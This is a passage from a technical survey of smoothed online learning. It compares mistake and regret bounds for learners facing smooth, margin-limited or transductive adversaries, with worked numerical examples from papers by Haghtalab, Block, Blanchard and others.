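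If ε is 0.1, the noise can move the input by up to a tenth of the radius in any dimension, but the smoothness parameter σ falls from 0.1 in one dimension to 10^-10 in ten and 10^-100 in a hundred.

Whether this matters depends on how σ enters the bound. Since log₂(1/σ) equals n log₂(1/ε), a bound with log(1/σ) in it grows only in proportion to the dimension. For a hundred dimensions and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is about 332. A bound proportional to 1/σ, like the careless learner's, would be on the order of 10^100, which is more than the number of rounds and so doesn't limit mistakes at all. Even in one dimension, the difference between the midpoint learner and the careless one is 40 mistakes versus a million.

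Linear classifiers show that the better kind of bound is achievable in many dimensions. These rules weigh the n numbers, add them up, and answer according to the sign of the total. Block and Simchowitz's learner considers the set of all weightings that fit the past labels, finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside this set, and predicts with the weighting at its centre. Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of its volume, which plays the role of halving the interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes at most

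136 n ln n + 34 ln(T/(σδ)) + 56

mistakes when the reference distribution is uniform on the ball. For a hundred dimensions, ε = 0.1, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 71,000. That is a large number, but a σ of 10^-100 accounts for only about 7,800 of it, and most of the rest comes from the first term, which does not depend on the adversary's precision. The learner also runs in polynomial time. This is not possible for every class. Block and Simchowitz report earlier results showing that, in general, computationally efficient learners cannot avoid regret that grows as a power of T/σ, even when the data are realizable. For such classes, high-dimensional noise may leave a guarantee that no practical algorithm can achieve.

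Converting noise into a single σ also loses information. Suppose the learner already knows the right weights and only has to find the cut-off for the weighted total. In a hundred dimensions, noise of radius 0.1 spreads this total widely enough that the adversary is smooth with σ of about 1/80 when measured on the total alone. The midpoint learner then makes at most 27 mistakes in expectation over a million rounds. But an adversary that only has to satisfy σ = 10^-100 in the full space can do something the noise would not allow, which is to draw inputs from a slab less than 10^-100 thick, cut straight across the ball. It can then control the weighted total precisely enough to force more than 300 mistakes by binary search.

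Block and Simchowitz also study a condition that avoids part of this problem. They call an adversary *directionally smooth* if the input's position along every fixed direction has a limited density. This can hold even when the adversary is not σ-smooth in the full space for any σ above zero. Under this condition, they show that the perceptron, which adjusts its weights after each mistake, makes on the order of (T/σ_dir)^(2/3) mistakes on realizable data, where σ_dir measures directional smoothness. The guarantee relies on a weaker assumption and allows for some wrong labels, but it grows as a power of T instead of its logarithm. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while ln T is about 14.

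## From thresholds to every class of finite VC dimension

The midpoint learner works because thresholds are ordered along a line, and the ellipsoid learner works because linear rules have a convenient geometry. Most hypothesis classes have neither property. But every class of finite VC dimension contains a finite list of rules that approximate all the others, so a learner can work with that list instead of the whole class.

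### A finite stand-in for the class

Theorists call such a list a *cover*. Given a reference distribution and a small number ε, an ε-cover is a finite set of rules that contains a *proxy* for every rule in the class. A rule and its proxy disagree only on inputs whose total reference probability is at most ε. For thresholds with a uniform reference distribution, the fifty cut-offs 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99 form a 0.01-cover, because every other cut-off lies within 0.01 of one of them.

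David Haussler proved in 1995 that, for any reference distribution, a class of VC dimension d has an ε-cover of at most (41/ε)^d rules. For thresholds with ε = 0.01, this bound is 4,100 rules, although fifty are enough. The difference matters little because the mistake bound will depend only on the logarithm of the cover's size.

An unrestricted adversary can make a cover useless by presenting only inputs on which the correct rule and its proxy disagree, but a σ-smooth adversary can give those inputs a probability of at most ε/σ. Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) point out that a cover good enough for the reference distribution can therefore serve for every smooth distribution. However, the learner must know the reference distribution to build the cover.

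Now suppose that the data are realizable and the adversary fixes the correct rule, the target, before the game starts. The learner builds a cover with ε = σ/T² and predicts by majority vote among the rules in the cover that fit all the labels so far.

In any round, the chance that the input falls where the target and its proxy disagree is at most ε/σ, which is 1/T². Over T rounds, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/T. If it never happens, the proxy stays on the list throughout, and the usual limit for a majority vote applies, which is the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. If it does happen, the learner may lose the proxy and could err in all T rounds. But T mistakes with a probability of at most 1/T add at most one to the average. Altogether,

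expected mistakes ≤ d log₂(41T²/σ) + 1.

For d = 1, σ = 10^-6 and a million rounds, the bound is about 66. The midpoint learner's bound for thresholds was 40, and most of the difference comes from the factor 41T², which replaces the earlier bound's T. The new bound also grows slowly, rising by about 20 mistakes for each unit of VC dimension if the game lasts a thousand times longer.

The adversary may not adapt the target, but it may still adapt its inputs to everything that has happened, because the limit of 1/T² applies in each round regardless of the past.

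### A target chosen during the game

In the threshold game, the adversary could choose each label after seeing the prediction, as long as some threshold fitted all the labels. The cover argument requires a target fixed in advance, because it shows only that the inputs are unlikely to fall where one given target and its proxy disagree. An adversary that chooses its target later can look for a rule that differs from its proxy where the inputs landed. Any single rule is unlikely to do so, but the class may contain infinitely many rules, so one of them might.

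Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024), in *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification*, give an example in which this determines whether the learner can succeed. Each rule in their class answers yes on some finite set of points in the interval and no everywhere else. Any two of these rules differ at finitely many points, which have probability zero under the uniform distribution, so the rule "always no" covers the whole class for every ε. If the adversary fixes the target in advance, "always no" makes no mistakes, with probability one. But if the adversary draws T independent uniform inputs and labels each one by tossing a coin, every learner errs in half the rounds on average, because no learner can predict the coins. Yet the class still contains a rule that fits all the labels, the one that answers yes at exactly the inputs labelled yes. Requiring smooth inputs doesn't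 help the learner, since independent uniform draws already meet that requirement.

This class has infinite VC dimension. For classes of finite VC dimension, the cover may be accurate for all rules at once, meaning that no rule differs from its proxy on more than a few of the inputs drawn. Standard VC theory proves this when the inputs are independent. The proof uses a hypothetical second sample, drawn the same way as the first, and swaps individual inputs between the two. Each swap leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a class of finite VC dimension produces relatively few distinct labellings to check on any finite sample.

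The swapping step fails against an adaptive adversary. Suppose the adversary draws its first input from the whole interval and all later ones from whichever half contains the first. The inputs might all lie on the left in one sample and all on the right in the other. If we swap only the first inputs, both samples become impossible, because the adversary never draws from both halves. Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) note that tracking every combination of swaps makes the number of possible next inputs grow exponentially.

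The difficulty comes from the dependence between inputs, not from the adversary seeing the learner's predictions. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that an optimal adversary can do equally well without seeing them if it follows a plan written in advance, in which each distribution may depend on the earlier inputs and labels.

### The coupling argument

Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) solved the problem with a *coupling*, which means generating two random processes together to compare them draw by draw. The first is the adversary's sequence of inputs, and the second is a much larger collection of independent draws from the reference distribution.

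Suppose for simplicity that the inputs come from a finite scale of equally likely points. In each round the adversary picks a set S that contains a fraction σ of the points, and the input is drawn uniformly from S. The coupling produces this input in three steps.

1. Draw k points independently and uniformly from the whole scale, ignoring S.
2. If any of them fall in S, choose one of those at random as the adversary's input.
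3. If none of them falls in S, draw the input separately from S.

In both cases the input has the distribution the adversary wanted, because a uniform draw that lands in S is equally likely to be any point of S. The k points are also uniform draws, because the first step does not depend on S. Each point misses S with probability 1 − σ, so the third step is needed with probability (1 − σ)^k.

The adversary then sees the input, picks its next set in whatever way it likes, and the procedure starts again with k new points. The adversary's choices cannot influence the new points. After T rounds there are kT independent uniform draws, and all of the adversary's inputs are among them except with probability at most

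T(1 − σ)^k.

For σ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, taking k = 1,146 makes the failure probability at most 1%. When the procedure succeeds, the roughly 1.15 million independent draws contain all 1,000 inputs, however the adversary correlated them. In general, k has to be about (1/σ) ln(T/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability. Every other smooth distribution is a mixture of uniform draws from sets at least as large as S, so for those the procedure first picks a set at random according to the mixture.

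This procedure exists only in the proof. It works because adding points to a sample can never reduce the number of points on which a rule and its proxy disagree. So if the cover is accurate for every rule at once on the kT independent draws, it is at least as accurate on the adversary's T inputs. The standard theory applies to the independent draws.

Because k times as many draws contain about k times as many disagreements, the cover has to be about k times finer. This adds only about d log₂ k to the logarithm of the cover's size, or roughly 10 per unit of VC dimension when k is 1,146.

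We can use this to repair the mistake bound for an adversary that chooses its target as it goes. The learner gives every rule in the cover a weight and predicts with the weighted majority. Because a proxy may now err a few times, the learner halves a rule's weight after each error instead of striking the rule out. It makes at most about 2.4(m + log₂ N) mistakes, where m is the number of errors made by the best rule in the cover and N is the number of rules in the cover. By Haghtalab and colleagues' estimates, m and log₂ N are both of order d log(T/σ) for a suitable cover. The mistake bound therefore still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, although its constants are worse than for a fixed target.

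### The regret bound

When no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can run an algorithm called Hedge on the cover. Hedge also lowers the weights of rules that err, but it picks the rule for each prediction at random, in proportion to the weights. Its regret against the best rule in a list of N rules is at most of order √(T ln N). Regret against the whole class also includes the extra mistakes that the best rule in the cover makes compared with the best rule in the class, and the coupling keeps the number of these mistakes small.

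Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) conclude that for every class of VC dimension d, some learner has an expected regret against every adaptive σ-smooth adversary of at most order

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to factors that grow even more slowly than the logarithms. Against independent draws, the corresponding figure is √(Td). With d = 10, σ = 10^-6 and a million rounds, and with all constants set to 1, smoothness raises the regret from about 3,200 to about 16,000. Making the adversary a million times more precise, with σ = 10^-12, raises it by only about another quarter.

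They also prove that no learner can do much better in general. For every d and σ with dσ ≤ 1, there is a class of VC dimension d for which the adversary can force every learner to have regret of at least order √(Td log(1/(σd))). The construction extends the earlier threshold game on pieces of length σ by grouping the pieces into d equal blocks and giving each rule one cut-off in every block. The VC dimension is d because the class can label one input per block in every possible way, but not two inputs in the same block. The adversary runs its binary search on the pieces of each block in turn.

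With σ = 10^-6 and d = 10, each block has 100,000 pieces and yields 16 mistakes on realizable data, so a deterministic learner makes 160 mistakes in the first 160 rounds. If the target is fixed in advance, the cover bound over a million rounds is about 650.

Earlier, in 2011, Rakhlin and colleagues proved that linear classifiers are learnable against smoothed adversaries, but left open whether every class of finite VC dimension is. Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) proved a bound in terms of the VC dimension, but only for oblivious adversaries. For adaptive ones, they needed a stricter kind of cover made of *brackets*. A bracket is a pair of functions that disagree with probability at most ε, where one outputs yes wherever the other does. Every rule in the class must lie between the two functions of some bracket. Rules in the same bracket can then differ only on the fixed set where its two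 functions disagree, so a finite number of these sets is enough to control the whole class.

Linear classifiers, polytopes and rules defined by polynomials require few brackets, so the 2020 bound for them is close to the later one. But according to the 2021 paper, other classes can require infinitely many brackets even when their VC dimension is small. The coupling avoids this problem because it does not need brackets.

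Finite VC dimension is therefore enough for every known reference distribution, but it isn't necessary for all of them. Raman and colleagues consider a class of rules that each answer yes on a finite set of rational numbers and no elsewhere. The class has infinite VC dimension, but a uniform draw from the interval is rational with probability zero, so "always no" agrees with every rule on a smooth adversary's inputs with probability one. If the reference distribution puts all its weight on one input, the adversary can present only that input, and every class becomes learnable.

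### The cost of efficient algorithms

These bounds are on the number of mistakes, not on computing time. A learner that keeps the whole cover on a list would take far too long to run. With d = 10, σ = 10^-6 and a million rounds, the cover could contain up to about 10^196 rules under the formula for the fixed-target learner.

A practical learner would instead train on the data it has seen. Theorists model this with an *oracle*, a routine that takes labelled examples and returns the rule in the class with the fewest errors on them. Each call counts as one step. In 2022, two groups independently published the first oracle-based algorithms for smoothed adversaries.

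In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022) have the learner draw extra inputs from the reference distribution and label them at random. It adds these to the real examples and calls the oracle once per round. The method again relies on the coupling. Because the adversary's future inputs resemble a selection from a larger set of reference draws, the learner can use its own draws in their place. The extra randomness also keeps the learner's rule from changing too abruptly between rounds.

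For two labels, this learner's regret is of order √(Td/√σ) and the slow learner's is √(Td ln(1/σ)). The difference is large when σ is small. The table gives roughly how many rounds each learner needs before its regret falls to one mistake per hundred rounds, for d = 10, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| σ | Slow learner | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460,000 | 1 million |
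| 10^-6 | 1.4 million | 100 million |
| 10^-100 | 23 million | 10^55 |

At a σ of 10^-100, the value from the earlier example of noise in a hundred dimensions, the efficient algorithm's guarantee is worthless.

Better algorithms cannot close the gap in general. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) prove that any algorithm whose running time is of smaller order than √(d/σ) has regret of at least order √(T√(d/σ)) on some problem. Their own algorithm's regret depends on σ in the same way. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for learners that must commit to a rule from the class before each input arrives. Even with an oracle, such a learner needs time of at least order 1/√σ in the worst case, which is about a thousand steps for σ = 10^-6 and 10^50 for σ = 10^-100.

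These are worst cases over all classes, and linear classifiers avoid them if the data are realizable and the reference distribution is uniform on a ball. In the earlier example with a hundred dimensions, σ = 10^-100 and a million rounds, the cover argument gives a bound of about 37,700 expected mistakes for a fixed target, but its list could contain more than 10^11,000 rules. The ellipsoid learner of Block and Simchowitz has a higher bound, about 71,000, but it computes only one new ellipsoid after each mistake.

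The ellipsoid bound also grows more slowly than the cover bound as the adversary becomes more precise. Reducing σ by a factor of a thousand adds about 1,000 mistakes to the cover bound and about 235 to the ellipsoid bound. Block and Simchowitz extend the ellipsoid method to boundaries defined by polynomials, and to linear rules with K labels, for which the bound grows roughly with K². So efficient learning can still be possible when σ is small, but a developer would need a class with enough structure to exploit.

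### When there are too many labels

So far, the learner has mostly chosen between two labels. Raman and colleagues prove that with an unlimited number of labels, a class can be unlearnable in the smoothed game, even at σ = 1, and still be learnable in the usual sense, where a learner trains on a sample of independent draws and then predicts fresh inputs from the same distribution.

Each rule in this class has a list of distinct points in the interval and one bit, 0 or 1, for each point. The rule labels a point on its list with the whole list and the bits up to that point, so the third point's label includes the first three bits. It labels any input not on the list with the list and a star. A single label therefore reveals the whole list, but it may reveal only some of the bits or none.

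Learning from a training sample is easy because the learner needs to keep only the example whose label shows the most bits. Any rule that agrees with that example also fits the rest of the sample. A known theorem implies that a class is learnable from independent draws if every sample can be compressed to one example in this way.

In the online game, the adversary draws T uniform inputs, makes them the list in order of appearance, and sets the bits by tossing coins. The first label reveals every later input, but the learner still errs with probability at least one half in every round because each correct label includes a coin toss it has not yet seen. The rule with the right list and bits makes no mistakes, so the regret is at least T/2.

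The example relies on an adversary that chooses each label knowing the whole sequence of inputs, including those that have not yet arrived. In the earlier work on smoothed learning, a label could depend only on the inputs up to that round. Raman and colleagues leave open whether the separation holds for that weaker adversary.

The exception also requires an enormous number of labels. With K labels, they show that some learner's regret is at most of order √(TG log(TK/σ²)) against an oblivious adversary, where G is the graph dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two labels. Since K appears only inside the logarithm, the regret per round still tends to zero unless log K grows about as fast as T. Their lower bound becomes proportional to T once K reaches about 2^(T log T), a number with thousands of digits when T is 1,000. A filter that only blocks or allows messages has two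 labels, so the exception doesn't affect it.

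## What changes when the learner does not know the reference distribution

The midpoint learner needs the reference distribution to halve the remaining probability, and the general learner needs it to build its cover. A developer rarely has such a description of future inputs. If the reference distribution exists but the learner does not know it, smoothness still limits the adversary, though the learner cannot tell how much of the remaining probability each mistake removes.

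Suppose the learner instead halves the length of the disagreement region with each mistake. After 30 mistakes the region is about a billionth of the interval long, but it may still hold nearly all the reference probability. The adversary can then keep choosing points in it, because smoothness limits how often the adversary can choose from a set only when that set has little reference probability.

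### A binary search hidden in the reference distribution

Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, proves that this ignorance can be expensive for every learner, however it places its cut-off. For each d there is a class of VC dimension d with the following property. For any σ below 1, any number of rounds T and any learner, some σ-smooth adversary with a realizable target forces an expected number of mistakes of at least the smaller of

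(1/12)√(dT(1 − σ)/σ) and T/24.

Block, Rakhlin and Shetty had proved a similar bound for one popular learner in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024). Blanchard credits them with extending the bound to all learners and reaching the same result.

When d = 1, the class consists of thresholds. The earlier upper bound for thresholds holds for any reference distribution the learner knows, so we can directly compare the known and unknown cases.

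| σ | Rounds | Known reference distribution: expected mistakes at most | Unknown reference distribution: expected mistakes at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one million | 27 | 829 |
| 0.01 | one billion | 37 | 26,220 |
| 10^-6 | one million | 40 | 41,667 |
| 10^-6 | one billion | 50 | 2.6 million |

The adversary runs the same binary search as in the unrestricted game, but more slowly. Before play begins, it tosses N coins to fix the labels. These labels determine the path of the search, a series of N nested midpoints that starts at 0.5. In most rounds the adversary presents the input 0, whose label is always no. With a small probability q it presents the next midpoint instead. The learner cannot predict the coin that fixed the midpoint's label, so it errs on half of these inputs.

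To make this adversary smooth, Blanchard chooses a reference distribution that gives the input 0 probability σ and divides the rest equally among the N midpoints. Each midpoint then has a reference probability of nearly 1/N, so the adversary may present it with probability q as long as N is at most about 1/(qσ). A smaller q allows more midpoints, but the adversary needs more rounds to present them all. With σ = 0.01, setting q = 1 allows only about 100 midpoints. Lowering q to about 1% allows nearly 10,000, and a million rounds are just enough to present them. The learner errs on about half of them, or nearly 5,000. The formula gives only 829 because the proof uses loose constants.

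When σ is 10^-6, a million rounds are too few for this balance, and the lower bound of T/24 applies instead. Until the game has lasted about four million rounds, the adversary can make the learner err in at least one round in 24.

A learner that knew this reference distribution would make at most one mistake, because it could infer every label on the path except the last from the positions of the midpoints. For example, if the distribution gives some probability to 0.75 and none to 0.25, the label of 0.5 must be no.

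The construction needs numbers with about 10,000 binary digits. On 64-bit numbers, the earlier limit of 64 mistakes holds whether or not the learner knows the reference distribution, so a filter that uses a single stored score is in less danger than the lower bound suggests. Longer inputs lack this protection. A message of 1,250 bytes has 10,000 bits, so the adversary could use the construction with thresholds on an alphabetical list of all such messages.

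### Fitting the past data

The standard way to train a learner without knowing where its data come from is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which chooses the rule that fits the past data best. Block and colleagues prove that ERM also works on smooth data if the labels are *well-specified*, meaning that each label equals the output of one rule in the class, fixed in advance, plus noise that averages to zero for every input. For yes-or-no labels without noise, this is the same as realizability.

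Under this assumption, the squared differences between ERM's predictions and those of the correct rule add up to at most order √(dT)/σ, up to logarithmic factors. When labels are yes-or-no and noiseless, this sum is the number of mistakes ERM makes.

The proof uses the fact that, in a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that starts at 1, at most a fraction ε of the first T numbers can exceed the average of those before them by a factor of (2 ln T)/ε. Block and colleagues apply this to the probability density that the adversary assigns to a given input in each round, divided by the maximum that smoothness allows. Each time the density is far above its past average, it raises that average, so this can't happen often. In most rounds, therefore, the next input comes from parts of the space that past inputs have covered, where a rule that fits those inputs is likely to be right.

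ERM can still do much worse than a learner that uses the reference distribution. When several rules fit the past equally well, ERM may choose any of them, so it may behave like the careless learner, which answers yes above the highest no and made 1/σ mistakes against the earlier adversary. Block and colleagues force more mistakes with an adversary that moves more slowly. It draws each input uniformly from a window of length σ, labels it no, and slides the window a small step to the right after each mistake. With σ = 0.01 and a step of 0.0001, every round has at least a 1% chance of a mistake, and the window takes 9,900 steps to cross the interval. The learner makes nearly 9,900 mistakes in a million rounds. The reference distribution here is uniform, and the midpoint learner's expected total is at most 27 mistakes.

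If the labels need not be well-specified, ERM can fail even when there is only one possible input. With the earlier pair of rules, "always block" and "always allow", ERM follows the majority of past labels. The adversary can therefore predict ERM's answer and make ERM err in every round, even if the adversary must commit to each label before seeing the prediction. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, trace this failure to work by Hannan in 1957 and attribute it to instability, since changing a single label can switch ERM to a completely different rule.

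### Using past inputs in place of the reference distribution

Blanchard's algorithm, R-Cover, allows arbitrary labels and needs to know neither the reference distribution nor σ. Its expected regret is at most

C ln^(5/2)(T) √(dT/σ),

where C is an unspecified constant. The lower bound has the same form without the logarithmic factor, so no learner can improve much on the way this bound depends on d, T and σ.

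A simpler version, called Cover, contains the main idea. It splits the game into K blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, it groups the rules that give identical labels to all the inputs seen so far and keeps one rule from each group. A class of VC dimension d has at most about T^d such groups, so the learner can run Hedge on a finite list of rules until the block ends. The learner builds this cover from past inputs, so it does not need to know the reference distribution.

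The list becomes inadequate when the adversary moves to a region where rules from the same group disagree. Smoothness limits how often that can happen. If the adversary sends a fraction q of its inputs to a new region, that region must have a reference probability of at least qσ. The reference probabilities of separate regions add up to at most 1, so the adversary can move to at most 1/(qσ) of them. With σ = 0.01, it can move all its inputs to a new region at most 100 times, or 1% of them at most 10,000 times. Blanchard proves a version of this limit, with an extra factor of order ln² T, for the number of blocks in which past inputs are a poor guide to the new ones.

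Short blocks keep the list up to date, but restarting Hedge in each one adds regret. Long blocks leave the learner with an old list. With the best block length, Cover's regret is of order (dT²/σ)^(1/3) up to logarithms, so it grows as T^(2/3).

R-Cover reduces this to √T by using blocks of many lengths. It splits the game in half, then keeps splitting each half, for about log₂ T levels. In the first half of any block, it can use only the information it had when the block started. For the second half, it lists every labelling of the first half's inputs that some rule in the class fits, and starts a smaller copy of itself from each one. A modified Hedge then chooses among the copies. Its regret depends on how much their losses differ from its own, so stretches in which the copies agree add little regret.

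For games of ordinary length, this result is useful only for describing how fast regret grows. With σ = 0.01, d = 1 and C = 1, the bound over a million rounds is about seven million mistakes, because ln^(5/2)(T) is about 710. The bound drops below the number of rounds only after nearly 300 million rounds.

### Numerical predictions, probabilities and efficient algorithms

Blanchard also covers learners that predict a number instead of a yes or no, but the guarantee there holds only relative to a rule chosen before the game. It doesn't establish whether the learner can also do nearly as well as the rule that turns out best on the inputs actually drawn. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, prove that it can when the loss is the squared error. Their regret bound is of order d + √((1/σ − 1)dT), up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the pseudo-dimension,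 a version of the VC dimension for rules that output numbers.

The Hedge-Cover algorithm runs Hedge over a collection of imaginary experts. Each expert follows the first rule on a fixed list that agrees with its own past predictions, except in certain rounds, where its prediction is set in advance. Experts with fewer exceptions start with more weight. Smoothness limits how many exceptions an expert needs to do about as well as the best rule, which limits the regret. For a game of T rounds, the collection has (2T + 1)^T members, or more than 10^3,300 when T is 1,000. Low regret is therefore possible in principle, but the algorithm is impractical to run.

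Chen and Yu also prove that no learner can do substantially better, even for linear predictors, if the inputs have at least two coordinates. With a single coordinate, however, the best regret grows only logarithmically with T, so for some classes a learner can achieve low regret without knowing the reference distribution. They also find that for some classes with well-specified labels, regret must grow in proportion to the size of the noise once the noise is large, and they correct the earlier analysis of ERM to reflect this.

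A learner may instead have to state a probability for each label. Under *log loss*, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the label that occurred, which is infinite if that probability was zero. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) keep the penalty finite by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every candidate rule. With two labels and a mixing weight of 0.01, for example, no label gets a probability below about 0.005, so no single penalty exceeds about 5.3. Their learner then runs Hedge on a cover that it rebuilds from past inputs at the start of each block, much as Cover does.

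If the labels are well-specified, Liu and Roy prove a regret bound of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms, for classes whose ε-covers grow like (1/ε)^d. They also prove a lower bound that essentially matches for some natural classes. Earlier work achieved faster rates when the learner knows the reference distribution, so the gap between the two cases also appears when the loss is not a count of mistakes.

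None of these methods for arbitrary labels is practical to run. Voitovych and colleagues give the first algorithm that handles arbitrary labels without knowing the reference distribution and needs only one call per round to an oracle that finds the best-fitting rule. Before each prediction, the algorithm draws a new random number from a bell curve for every past input. The oracle then minimises the past errors plus these random terms. The randomness keeps a single label from changing the learner's predictions abruptly, which fixes the instability of plain ERM. The algorithm also does not need to know σ or the length of the game.

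This learner's regret is of order d√(T/σ) up to logarithmic factors, which is a factor of √d above the optimum. For d = 10 and σ = 10^-6, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about a trillion rounds to reduce its regret to an average of one mistake per hundred rounds. The efficient learner that can draw samples from the reference distribution needs about 100 million.

### The sense in which the two cases are alike

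Despite these gaps, some papers treat knowledge of the reference distribution as inessential. Blanchard and colleagues ask which families of distributions the adversary may use if learning is to remain possible for every class of finite VC dimension. Their answer is a condition they call *generalized smoothness*: some reference distribution μ and some function ρ must satisfy

D(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)) for every permitted distribution D and every set of inputs A,

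where ρ(x) tends to zero as x does. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(x) = x/σ. If ρ(x) is √x instead, a set with a reference probability of one in a million may receive a probability of up to one in a thousand.

If a family violates the condition, the adversary has infinitely many non-overlapping regions and can hit each with at least some fixed probability. It can treat the regions as points on a scale and run its binary search on them, so the learner keeps making mistakes in a fixed share of rounds. If the family meets the condition, Blanchard and colleagues give algorithms that achieve low regret without knowing the family. The same families are therefore learnable whether or not the learner knows them. Blanchard and Kpotufe had already shown that, for thresholds and linear classifiers, a single learner succeeds on every learnable family without knowing which one it faces.

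These results concern whether the regret per round eventually reaches zero. Both papers note that the speed is a separate matter, and it depends on σ differently when the learner does not know the reference distribution. A learner that knows the distribution can halve the remaining probability with each mistake, so its regret grows with the number of halvings from 1 to σ, which is log₂(1/σ). A learner that does not know it can find out where the probability lies only from the inputs that arrive, and may incur regret separately in each of the 1/(qσ) regions the adversary can open.

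The effect of not knowing the reference distribution depends on σ and on the labels. If no rule fits the labels perfectly, regret grows roughly as √T whether or not the distribution is known. Montasser and colleagues summarise it as of order √(dT log(T/σ)) when the distribution is known, compared with √(dT/σ) when it is unknown. With d = 1, a million rounds, and all constants and other logarithms ignored, a σ of 0.01 gives regret of about 4,300 in the known case and 10,000 in the unknown case. For σ = 10^-6, the figures are about 5,300 and a million, which is the total number of rounds.

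On realizable data, not knowing the reference distribution also changes how the number of mistakes grows with T, from logarithmic to √T, and makes a very small σ far more harmful. At σ = 10^-100, a learner of thresholds that knows the distribution makes at most about 353 mistakes in a million rounds. If the learner does not know the distribution, an adversary can make it err in at least one round in 24 for more than 10^100 rounds.

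## Other restrictions: margins, known inputs, random counterexamples and abstention

Smoothness stops the binary search by limiting how tightly the adversary can concentrate its inputs. Other restrictions also stop it, and some involve no distribution. Each depends on something else that a developer would have to know or control.

### A gap around the boundary

A *margin* of γ means that no input lies within distance γ of the boundary between yes and no. The adversary still chooses the inputs and their order, but it cannot present the very close cases that the binary search needs.

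For thresholds, the midpoint learner then makes at most log₂(1/γ) mistakes. Each mistake at least halves the disagreement region, and the input that caused it becomes one end of the region. The correct cut-off lies inside the region and at least γ from that end, so the region can never be shorter than γ. With γ = 10^-6, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. This bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so patching eventually ends, whereas the smoothed bound rises by one whenever the number of rounds doubles.

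The classic margin result is a limit on the mistakes made by the perceptron, an algorithm that starts with all its weights at zero. After a mistake, it adds the input to its weights if the true label was yes and subtracts it if the label was no. Montasser and colleagues credit Novikoff with proving in 1962 that, when the inputs have length at most 1, the perceptron makes at most on the order of 1/γ² mistakes, where γ is the margin.

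The proof compares these weights with a correct set of weights, scaled to length 1. Because of the margin, every mistake increases their inner product by at least γ. Every mistake also increases the squared length of the perceptron's weights by at most 1, because the perceptron changes its weights only when they put the input on the wrong side. After M mistakes, the inner product is at least Mγ and the length is at most √M. The inner product cannot exceed the length, so Mγ ≤ √M, and M is at most 1/γ².

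This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it suits inputs with many coordinates. But it grows quickly as the margin shrinks, and at γ = 0.001 it allows a million mistakes. Montasser and colleagues cite a later bound of order n log(1/γ) for n coordinates, which is about 690 for the same margin and a hundred coordinates if we set the constant to 1. They also warn that the length of an input typically grows like √n. Without rescaling, the perceptron's bound becomes n/γ², so a margin of 0.1 with a hundred coordinates allows 10,000 mistakes instead of 100.

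The perceptron runs without a value for the margin γ, but a developer needs one to say when patching will end. The margin is a property of the task, so the developer cannot easily create one. Rounding every risk score to three digits, for example, can give the same score to a message the filter should block and one it should allow, and then no threshold classifies both correctly. Rejecting all inputs near the boundary does not work either, because the developer does not yet know where the boundary is.

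### Inputs known in advance

In transductive online learning, the adversary must announce all its inputs, in order, before the first prediction. It can still choose each label after seeing the prediction, but it can't choose inputs in response to earlier labels. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, attribute this game to 1997 work by Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour. Their example is an airport that plans its passport-control shifts knowing the flight schedule but not which days will be busy.

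Thresholds can label a million known inputs in only 1,000,001 ways, so a majority vote over these labellings makes at most 19 mistakes. The adversary can force all 19 by announcing the middle input first, then the two quarter points, then the midpoints of the four remaining gaps, and so on. At each level, exactly one new point lies in the range where the threshold could still be, and the adversary can make the learner err there. The adversary can therefore still use binary search, but it has to announce in advance every point that the search might need. Each extra mistake roughly doubles the length of the list, and 19 mistakes take 524,287 inputs.

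The same counting argument works for other classes. A class of VC dimension d can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718, so a majority vote makes at most d log₂(en/d) mistakes. For d = 10 and a million inputs, the bound is about 180 mistakes.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that only three growth rates are possible. If the VC dimension is infinite, the adversary can force a mistake on every input. If the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the number of mistakes grows like log n. If both are finite, it stays below a constant. Rates between log n and n, such as √n, are impossible because the majority vote keeps mistakes to order log n whenever the VC dimension is finite. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the class contains rules that act like thresholds on arbitrarily long lists of inputs. The adversary can announce one of those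 lists in the order just described and force about log₂ n mistakes, so rates between a constant and log n are also impossible.

When the Littlestone dimension is a finite number D, the learner makes at most D mistakes even without knowing the inputs in advance. For a learner who does know them, the 1997 work proved that the adversary can always force at least order √(log D) mistakes, and Hanneke and colleagues raised this to order log D. Daga and Ramu report that Chase, Hanneke, Moran and Shafer have since proved a tight bound of order √D. For D = 10,000, with constants set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, the three bounds are about 4, 13 and 100. So knowing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of mistakes, but the adversary can still force many when D is large.

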